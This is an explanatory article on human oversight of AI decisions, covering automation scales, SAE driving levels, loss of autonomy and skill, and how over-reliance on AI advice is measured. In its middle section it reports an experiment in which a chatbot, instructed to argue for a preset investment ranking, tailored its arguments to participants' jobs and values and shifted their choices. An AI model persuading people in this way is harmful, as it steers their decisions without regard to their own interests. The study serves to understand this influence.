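# Human Autonomy and Final Decisions in AI Systems: Over-reliance, Multiple Options and Emergency Stops

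## How people and AI systems share a decision

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does, judges its output and can step in. Demand for it has grown as software has moved into decisions that people used to make alone, such as diagnosing patients, approving credit, assessing welfare claims and driving cars. Many countries now have rules requiring it. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, people must be able to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses.

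How much the person contributes varies widely, as two cases show. In the first, a radiologist is reading a mammogram on which software has outlined a small region and labelled it suspicious. She can agree, disagree or look again, and the suggestion has no effect on the patient until she signs her report.

In the second, a person sits in a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. The person may be in the driver's seat of a private car, with a duty to watch the road and take the wheel when necessary, or may be a passenger in a driverless taxi. Either way, the car keeps moving if the person does nothing.

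The two cases differ more on that last point than in their technology. If the person falls asleep, the car's software keeps putting its choices into effect, while the radiologist's software has still only made a suggestion.

### Decision support and automation

The radiologist's software is decision support, which gives a person information or advice and leaves the action to them. She makes the final decision, after which the action needs no further approval. With automation, the software carries out some or all of the task itself.

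Hospitals arrange decision support in two main ways, which *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) calls sequential and concurrent. In a sequential workflow, the clinician reads the scan before seeing the AI's output, while in a concurrent workflow the output is available from the start. The clinician decides in both, but in the sequential workflow they can compare the AI's suggestion with a view they have already formed.

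A single department can also use AI to support some decisions and automate others. Jia and colleagues propose sorting cases into three streams, handled by the AI alone, the clinician alone or both together. Their example is a program that examines biopsies of the colon and rectum, roughly 30 to 40% of which are normal. The program would report some of the normal biopsies without human review and send all other biopsies to a pathologist, with or without its own opinion.

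The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against assuming that a decision is free of automation because a person makes the final choice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) explains that the software has already determined which data matter and drawn inferences from them before anyone sees its suggestion. A person who then accepts the suggestion mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias) adds little to the decision. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on such suggestions to treat the system as if it were acting on its own, and to design their oversight accordingly.

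### The ten-level scale

Two categories are too few to describe arrangements like these. The best-known finer division is a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, built it into a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They started from the observation that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so choosing a level of automation also means choosing what the human's job will be.

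| Step | What the computer does | What that would mean for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The radiologist reads the scan unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The software lists every diagnosis that could apply |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It lists the three likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one | It names one diagnosis |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It files a report with that diagnosis once she approves |
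| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It files the report after ten minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It files the report and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It files the report and shows her a record if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It files the report and notifies her of cases it selects |
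| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | It files the report, and she has no part in the matter |

The important change comes between steps 5 and 6. Up to step 5, nothing happens without the person's consent. At step 6, the system acts unless the person objects, and from step 7 on, the person finds out about the action afterwards or not at all.

The radiologist who sees one suggestion on her screen is at step 4. If the software also drafts the report and files it when she approves, she is at step 5. The change may look small to her, since either way she reads a proposal and responds to it. The biopsies that Jia and colleagues would leave to the AI alone belong at step 7 or above, depending on what the pathologist is told about them.

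A driverless taxi is also at step 7 or above for every turn of the wheel. A screen may show the passenger what the car is doing, but nobody on board approves a lane change. A private car with a supervising driver fits the scale less well. It steers without first announcing the correction and allowing time for a veto, and the driver can overrule it by turning the wheel or pressing the brake. Step 7 is probably the nearest match, except that the driver has to notice the action by watching the road.

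Parasuraman and colleagues divided a system's work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each its own degree of automation, rather than describing the whole system with one number. The radiologist's software does much of the analysis but doesn't carry out any action, while a driverless taxi does nearly all the work in all four functions.

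Even so, the scale puts sequential and concurrent reading at the same step, although the radiologist's position differs between them. It also doesn't reflect the EDPS's point that a suggestion at step 4 may already have steered the person who formally decides. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of the levels more seriously than expected. The levels work best as a rough guide to who has to act for something to happen.

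### In the loop and on the loop

Lawyers and policymakers more often describe a person as in, on or out of "the loop". The phrase probably comes from control engineering, where a control loop is the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, responds, and senses the effect of its response. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) report that one of the earliest uses they could find is in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, in which a computer directs planes while the human controller stays out of the loop.

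*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms for human roles in AI systems in general. A human in the loop is an active part of the process. A human on the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary, and a system with the human out of the loop runs without direct intervention. By these definitions, the radiologist is in the loop, the supervising driver is on it, and the taxi passenger is out of it, at least for the driving.

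Merat and colleagues, a group of researchers from universities, carmakers and government bodies, wanted terms for what a driver is actually doing at a given moment. Their definitions combine two things, physical control of the car and monitoring of the situation:

- In the loop: the driver controls the car and monitors the situation.
- On the loop: the driver does not control the car but does monitor the situation.
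- Out of the loop: the driver does not monitor the situation, whoever or whatever is steering.

A driver who steers an ordinary car while lost in thought is therefore out of the loop. Monitoring requires the driver to look and to understand how the situation is likely to develop. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as regions on a continuum because a driver can be more or less engaged.

A person can be on the loop in one sense but not the other, and much of the trouble with oversight arises in these cases. An employer or a carmaker can give someone the role of supervisor, but that person is on the loop in the second sense only while paying attention.

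Driving also involves more than one loop. Merat and colleagues distinguish controlling steering and speed from moment to moment, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds or minutes, and choosing a destination and route over minutes or hours. The taxi passenger has left the first two loops but is still in the third, because they told the car where to go.

Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner to illustrate three arrangements that differ in how much a person in the loop can affect the result. In trivial monitoring, the program presents one route for the driver to accept or reject. In endpoint action, it presents several routes and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver and the program work out the route together, including the departure time and the number of stops.

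The distinction rests on a model from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a step-by-step procedure can compute. The model represents the human as an "oracle", an outside source that the machine consults during a computation. A consultation counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The power to halt the machine does not count, because a halted machine produces no result. A person who can only say "proceed" or "stop" therefore decides whether the machine's answer takes effect, but has no influence on what the answer is. The radiologist has more power as long as she can override the suggestion with her own diagnosis. The model should be applied to cars with care, because stopping a car, unlike halting a computation, can leave it somewhere dangerous, such as on a motorway.

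### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, sets out the standard vocabulary for cars in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It defines six levels, which don't correspond to the steps of the ten-level scale. A car at SAE Level 4 is far more automated than a system at step 4.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human must do |
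|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or else controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, supervise, and take over at once when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving, under limited conditions | Stay ready to resume driving when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under limited conditions, and copes with its own failures | Nothing, while the system is on |
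| 5 | As Level 4, wherever and whenever a typical driver could drive | Nothing, while the system is on |

Drivers must watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, summarizes the lower levels this way: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The supervising driver in the second opening case is at Level 2, no matter how little steering or pedal work is left to do.

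At Level 3 the person may look away but remains the fallback, who takes over when the system stops driving. When the car approaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, or detects a fault of its own, it issues a takeover request, and the person has to respond in time. At Level 4 the system is its own fallback. If something fails, it brings the car to a stable stop without help, so the person on board is a passenger and may sleep. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar example. Božović (2026) uses them in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* to explain why Level 5, which drops the limits on place and weather, is so hard to reach.

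The levels also differ in who controls when the system disengages. From Level 1 to Level 3, the system hands over control immediately when the human asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay after a passenger asks it to disengage, because someone who has been reading is not ready to take control of a moving car. The passenger may also ask the system to stop the car.

The manufacturer sets a car's SAE level, which describes the car's design. SAE International is explicit that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. Knowing that a car is at Level 2 therefore tells us the driver's duty, but not whether the driver is performing it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter on medical devices from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, uses the Level 2 car to show how a driver can become less able to perform that duty. Such a car might cover 100,000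 kilometres before it has an accident, and by then the driver may trust it too much to take control in time. The figure is only illustrative, but the reasoning applies equally to a radiologist whose software has been right for months.

### Three safeguards and the failures they answer

The most common safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, so that someone can catch the AI's errors before they take effect. This arrangement belongs to levels 1 to 5 of the ten-level scale, where nothing happens without a person's consent. Some tasks don't leave enough time for it. The RAPS chapter gives the example of a robot for eye surgery, where real-time human control may be less safe than letting the robot operate on its own and reviewing its results regularly.

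A person can also have the final decision without exercising any judgment. They may approve whatever appears on the screen (rubber-stamping) and so accept wrong advice (over-reliance). Offering several options, as at steps 2 and 3, is meant to prevent this. A radiologist given three candidate diagnoses has to compare them rather than simply agree. However, the list must be short enough to use. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a route planner could replace twenty yes-or-no questions with a single list of every combination of answers, but that list would have 2<sup>20</sup> entries, more than a million.

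An emergency stop ends the system's operation to avert imminent harm. It is meant for cases where the system is acting by itself and something is going wrong, when the other two safeguards are of little use. Either a person or a separate program that watches for danger can trigger it. It matters most from step 6 upwards, and in a driverless taxi it is nearly the only control the passenger still has over the driving. It works only if the system stops in a state that does acceptably little harm and someone or something else can take over its task.

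## What autonomy is and how AI advice can erode it

A person is kept in the loop partly to catch the machine's errors and partly to preserve human autonomy, which would matter even if the machine made no errors. Personal autonomy means self-government, or deciding and acting on one's own values. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines how AI advice affects autonomy in skilled work such as medicine and driving. It treats competence and authenticity as the two conditions of self-government. Competence means having the mental abilities that practical reasoning needs, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity means that the values behind a decision are the person's own and have not been distorted by outside influence. Some philosophers think autonomy includes more, but most accounts share this core.

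Freedom of choice concerns the options open to a person and the consequences of taking them. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, software that estimates whether a patient asking for opioid painkillers may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers, which can lead to losing their licence or even being prosecuted. A doctor may therefore judge a case well but not dare to act on that judgment. Buijsman and colleagues count this as a harm to autonomy too, but it comes from the penalties and would largely disappear if they were removed. Harm to autonomy is harder to notice when every option stays open but the person's judgment has changed.

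Control over a machine is also different from autonomy. A passenger in a driverless taxi has almost no control over the car, yet may have chosen the trip for their own reasons. A radiologist may have full power to override her software but lack the competence to know when she should. An autonomous car is "autonomous" only in the sense that it operates without continuous human input, which has nothing to do with values. A car can become more autonomous in this sense without reducing its passengers' autonomy.

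### Whose autonomy, and over what

A person can govern their life as a whole while depending on others for much of it. Buijsman and colleagues therefore separate global autonomy, which covers all of someone's activities, from autonomy in one domain of skill. Their example is a programmer who relies on a coding assistant and gets worse at writing code alone. They accept that this loss may not matter if she writes better programs with the assistant than she did without it, because she gives up some independence in one task but gets further with her larger aims. They worry more about cases where people hand over decisions and values.

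It also matters whose autonomy we mean. Much of the earlier research looked at the people a decision affects, such as job applicants and prisoners seeking parole, while Buijsman and colleagues look at the person who receives the advice. Protecting the autonomy of one group doesn't protect that of the other. A doctor who rejects the software's suggestion and imposes the treatment she prefers has kept her own autonomy but ignored her patient's. A pedestrian has no part in the arrangement between a driver and a car, and the driver's autonomy gives the pedestrian at most some safety.

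In medicine, patient autonomy means that patients decide about their own treatment. Informed consent is the minimum. In shared decision-making, which goes further, the clinician explains the options and their risks, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose together. This matters most when several options are defensible and the best one depends on how the patient weighs benefits against risks. In early prostate cancer, for instance, surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring can each be reasonable, depending on how a man weighs possible extra years of life against the risk of incontinence. When software ranks the treatments by expected survival, part of this trade-off is already settled for him. If his doctor passes on the top recommendation as the medical answer, he may never learn that the choice depended on his own priorities.

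NarxCare scores patients using a purchase history that can include painkillers bought for a pet. The patient could explain this in one sentence, but the software can't take the explanation into account, so it helps only if the doctor listens and is willing to depart from the score. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, offers the hypothesis that clinicians can draw out preferences that patients have not put into words, while software works only on recorded data. This may not hold for chatbots, which could ask patients about their priorities at greater length than a hurried doctor does, and using them that way would increase patient autonomy.

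### The erosion argument

The philosophical case against steady AI advice doesn't depend on the advice being wrong. It goes roughly like this:

- An autonomous choice needs reasons of one's own and the competence to weigh them.
- Steady AI advice takes the place of the weighing.
- Competence weakens when people stop using it.
- Steady AI advice therefore reduces autonomy, even when the advice is good.

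Buijsman and colleagues defend a similar view, but only for the domain in which the AI gives advice. They also put more weight on how hard it is to tell good advice from bad.

The usual reply is that people already rely on doctors, maps and calculators without becoming less autonomous. Advice can even make them more autonomous, as when a map lets a hiker plan routes they would never have considered without it. The strength of this reply depends on which premise it is meant to answer.

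### Relying on experts and tools

Autonomy plausibly requires that people who defer to someone can judge when doing so serves their own aims. Requiring them to weigh every reason themselves would be too strict, because nobody who followed a doctor's advice would then be autonomous. A patient who takes a surgeon's word has not weighed the medical evidence, but he has usually weighed whether to rely on the surgeon, based on things like her training and her answers to his questions. He can also get a second opinion if he starts to doubt her.

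Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI advice often makes even this difficult. The ability at stake is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which includes the feeling of doubt that prompts a second look. Most tools give people reason to doubt when something is wrong. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong. A radiologist who sees that a patient is not holding their breath during an MRI scan knows this will spoil the images and pauses the scan. AI systems rarely give such signs. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier produce a badly wrong answer with high stated confidence, so even the confidence score is an unreliable warning. Users are left with the system's overall accuracy, which does little to help them decide whether to trust its answer in a particular case.

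This objection is stronger against the comparison with tools than against the comparison with experts. Patients can't usually tell when a doctor is wrong either, and doctors can be very confidently wrong. Safeguards such as licensing, colleagues and second opinions do the most to protect patients, and AI systems could acquire similar ones. Buijsman and colleagues themselves propose warning users when a case differs greatly from the system's training data, although they acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. Their objection is serious for many present systems, but it isn't an objection to AI advice in general.

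### Advice when several answers are defensible

Experiments can partly answer whether advice replaces a person's own judgment. Researchers can give people wrong advice and count how many accept it. This doesn't work when several answers are reasonable, so in those cases researchers can detect influence only as a change in what people choose.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, designed an experiment for this situation. They asked 240 American adults with experience of the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data, a case for investing and a case against. The first rankings included all six possible orders, so there was no obvious winner. Participants then discussed their rankings with a chatbot and ranked the companies again.

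The chatbot argued throughout for one ranking, which the researchers had fixed in advance by rotating through the six orders. For half the participants, it connected its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and household. Independently of this, it adapted its tone to the personality of half the participants. The evidence and the sequence of arguments stayed the same for everyone.

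Among participants whose circumstances the chatbot used, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Adapting the tone had no reliable effect.

To see whether people moved towards the chatbot's view, Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company has to move:

F(x, y) = Σ |x(s) − y(s)|

Here x(s) is the position of company s in ranking x. With three companies, the distance can be 0, 2 or 4. If a participant starts with B, A, C and the chatbot argues for A, B, C, the distance is 2, and a participant who adopts the chatbot's ranking moves 2 towards it. On average, participants moved 0.98 towards the chatbot's ranking without the personal arguments and 1.48 with them.

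Participants who heard the personal arguments did not think better of the chatbot. On average, they rated the correctness of its ranking 5.42 out of 7, against 5.38 in the other group, and the two groups rated its trustworthiness and intelligence about the same. But those who heard the personal arguments reported feeling more influenced (5.20 against 4.46). Across all groups, people who began furthest from the chatbot's ranking moved furthest towards it, partly because they had more room to move, even though they judged its advice less correct.

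The chatbot's personal arguments look much more like salesmanship than help with weighing the options. Its conclusion had nothing to do with the participant, since it would have used the same person's job and values to argue for any of the six rankings. The arguments could still be seen as helping autonomy, because someone who values security has a good reason to prefer a stable company, and pointing this out helps them apply their own values.

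The result also bears on authenticity. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person is able to become aware of it, because otherwise they can't ask whether it fits who they are. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with a biased writing assistant. The writers tended to adopt its slant, including when the researchers asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted it. Rahman and colleagues' participants, by contrast, noticed that the chatbot was tailoring its arguments and influencing them, but were still swayed. So awareness may be necessary for authenticity, but it does not seem to protect people much from being influenced.

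The experiment gives good evidence that advice can steer a considered choice without affecting trust, but weaker evidence that people had stopped thinking for themselves, since a person who changes their mind after an argument may well have weighed it. Participants also invested no money and spent at most ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade. All of them talked to it, so some of the 26.7% who changed their ranking after a conversation with neither kind of tailoring might have done so on a second look anyway. The personal arguments made a difference only to the rankings. When participants rated how likely they were to invest, the gap between the chatbot's first and last choices shifted in its favour by about 27 points with or without those arguments.

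The effect might be larger for people who have not yet formed a view. In *Who's Sense is This?*, a short position paper without new data, Cheng and Houben (2026) argue that AI insights may displace people's own if the AI's arrive while their understanding is still vague. Rahman and colleagues' participants had at least made a ranking first, much like a clinician in a sequential workflow.

### Loss of skill

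Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic. Buijsman and colleagues say this is rarely a problem, but they point out that calculators are far more reliable than AI systems and that a calculator's serious failures are easier to spot. Someone who uses AI for a risky task may still need the skill to check the output, or to carry on when the system stops, so it matters whether AI advice weakens such skills.

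The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

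Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the day, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction (795 patients) and the three months after (648). They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

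Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Even with the AI on, the rate was only 25.3%, though this was not a statistically significant drop from the original rate.

Budzyń and colleagues are cautious about the cause. They did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, in January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

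In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) adds that the patient groups probably still differ after the adjustment. Zhou also notes the lack of data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching, and detection rates well below the American target of 35%.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the percentages in the table can be compared within each row but not between the two countries.

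| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on, which supports the reply that advice can expand what people can do. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate loss is still possible. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and two years of ordinary practice could have hidden any harm from the AI.

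Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the effect may wear off. This would also fit Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Lapses of attention are dangerous for patients, but they do not show that doctors have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma, which the erosion argument depends on.

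A Japanese study complicates this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and, much as in Poland, carried out examinations with and without it for three years. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. This study was not randomised either, and doctors may simply have learned over the three years. The Polish result is a reason for concern and further research, but the three studies together don't show that AI causes a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy.

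Evidence from other fields is suggestive but mostly weaker. Buijsman and colleagues cite finance professionals who reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and were less able to work without help. They also cite students who gave classmates better feedback with AI prompts but did significantly worse once the prompts were removed. They note that this study did not look at long-term effects. The students may never have acquired the skill, which is perhaps a more serious problem than losing it for anyone still in training.

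Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people who do risky tasks with AI also practice regularly without it, similar to the training that pilots must keep up. They know of no studies that test whether this practice would preserve people's ability to judge AI advice.

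## Over-reliance: definition, measurement and causes

Over-reliance on AI means accepting its advice when it is wrong, or letting it go ahead with a wrong action. People who lose the ability to judge the advice are likely to over-rely on it. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, is called under-reliance. A radiologist over-relies when she calls a harmless spot suspicious because the software marked it, and under-relies when she dismisses a mark on a real tumour.

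*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Avoiding over-reliance and under-reliance is not enough, because a person could do that by accepting everything from a system that happened to be right all week.

### Reliance, trust and automation bias

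Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Someone can trust a system and still overrule it, or distrust it and follow its advice to save time.

Pilots can rely on a warning more than they say they should. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots in a flight simulator whose warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although they could have checked five other indicators. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

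Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for records of behaviour. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people who accepted more of an AI's wrong advice tended to trust medical AI more, but the correlation was only 0.35. Trust statistically accounted for about an eighth of the variation in how much wrong advice people accepted.

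One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an answer because a machine produced it. Another is complacency, which Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe as wrongly assuming that a system is running smoothly and so not looking for problems. Over-reliance can also occur without either, as when a radiologist examines a scan carefully and makes the same mistake as the software.

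### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Much of this research goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing the same task with and without a computer aid. It distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

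Their 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

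*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the detailed results. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid didn't announce (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. Excessive trust doesn't explain this well, because on average they thought the aid announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

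Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses than students without it, 88.7 against 83.7. But the aid also led to errors that people working alone hardly ever made, and students with the aid did worse on the events it missed. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues summarised the result as better performance without the aid, which is true of those events but not of the total.

People who discuss human oversight tend to picture someone approving or rejecting a suggestion, so they can easily overlook omissions. A radiologist who examines only the regions her software has marked may judge every mark correctly and still miss a tumour that the software failed to detect.

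### Why agreement is a poor measure

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. But a competent person and a competent AI will often agree independently, so a high count may only mean that both were right.

Most researchers now use a sequential workflow, in which people answer once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. It lets researchers see who changed their answer and whether the new answer was better.

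Suppose two radiologists each judge whether 100 scans show a tumour. The AI is right on 80 scans and wrong on 20. Before seeing the AI's answers, both radiologists are right on 75 scans, and neither changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| Out of 100 scans | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 75 | 75 |
| Changed a wrong answer to match right advice | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
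| Changed a right answer to match wrong advice | 1 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Final answer matches the AI's | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Right advice rejected | 6 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Final answer right | 88 | 70 |

Both readers agree with the AI 80 times and change 15 answers, so neither count distinguishes them. But Reader A mostly changes her answer when the AI is right, which raises her score by 13. Reader B mostly changes answers when the AI is wrong, which lowers that reader's score by 5.

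The usual measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice accepted, which is 30% for Reader A and 75% for Reader B. The measure of under-reliance is the share of right advice rejected, which is 7.5% for Reader A and about 19% for Reader B. Both shares include cases where the advice made no difference. For example, five of the six wrong suggestions that Reader A accepted matched mistakes she had already made.

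Two narrower measures leave those cases out:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Reader A scores 70% on relative AI reliance and 93% on relative self-reliance, while Reader B scores 25% and 33%. On both measures, 100% is ideal.

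People can also notice an AI's error without changing their own answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, so they could partly tell them apart. But they revised their own ratings about equally often in both cases (21% and 17%). Counting only revisions would therefore make it look as if they had noticed almost none of the errors.

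The design works less well when people have no first answer to give. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) makes this point about students, who often turn to a chatbot because they don't know where to start. Asking for a first answer also makes people think before they see the advice, so these experiments may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use.

### How much AI advice influenced clinicians

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied a larger set of measures to four studies in which clinicians judged past cases before and after seeing AI advice. They report a total of 330 clinicians, although the four groups they describe add up to 314.

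Their influence index is the change in agreement between the person and the AI:

Influence index = A(final answer, AI) − A(first answer, AI)

Here A is agreement corrected for chance matches. An index of zero means the advice did not increase people's agreement with the AI. The last two rows of the table compare odds, and a value above 1 means the error was more common than the corresponding good decision.

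| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final answers matching the AI's | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Answers changed to match the AI's | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Misled by wrong advice, against resisting it | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Refusing a correction, against accepting it | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

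The radiologists reading MRI scans agreed with the AI 71% of the time, almost as often as the X-ray group, but the AI hardly influenced them. Their odds of refusing a correction were about seven times their odds of accepting one. They had some reason to refuse, since they were right 79% of the time on their own, compared with 80% for the AI. In all four studies, clinicians resisted wrong advice more often than it misled them, so under-reliance was at least as much of a problem as over-reliance.

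The X-ray study had the highest influence index, but it involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The MRI index is zero for the whole group but between 0.03 and 0.18 in every subgroup that Campagner and colleagues report, so it is safer to read it as very little influence than as none.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Checking advice takes effort, which people weigh against what they expect to gain. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a mistake would have consequences for them, as with an email to their boss, than when little is at stake, as with judging the mood of a tweet. Skitka's students had to look away from the moving target to check a prompt. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that, in the view of Skitka's group, beliefs about the computer's superiority matter most when contrary evidence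 is in plain sight, while attention and effort matter more when the evidence is harder to obtain.

Effort can't fully explain over-reliance, because people also accept wrong answers that are easy to check. One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested such a case with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI.

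They then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one:

Gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who copied the suggestion would have a gap of 3. When the suggestion was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 with a human label and 1.59 with an AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap with the human label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

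Most of the gap also appeared when teachers thought a colleague had suggested the grade, so a general tendency to grade closer to any suggestion may matter more than anything specific to AI. The experiment can't show how strong that tendency was, because every teacher saw a suggestion.

It is also unclear why the AI label mattered only for harsh grades. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026). A statistical analysis in the paper links most of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. But the teachers rated the grader's ability after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when it was harsh. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent.

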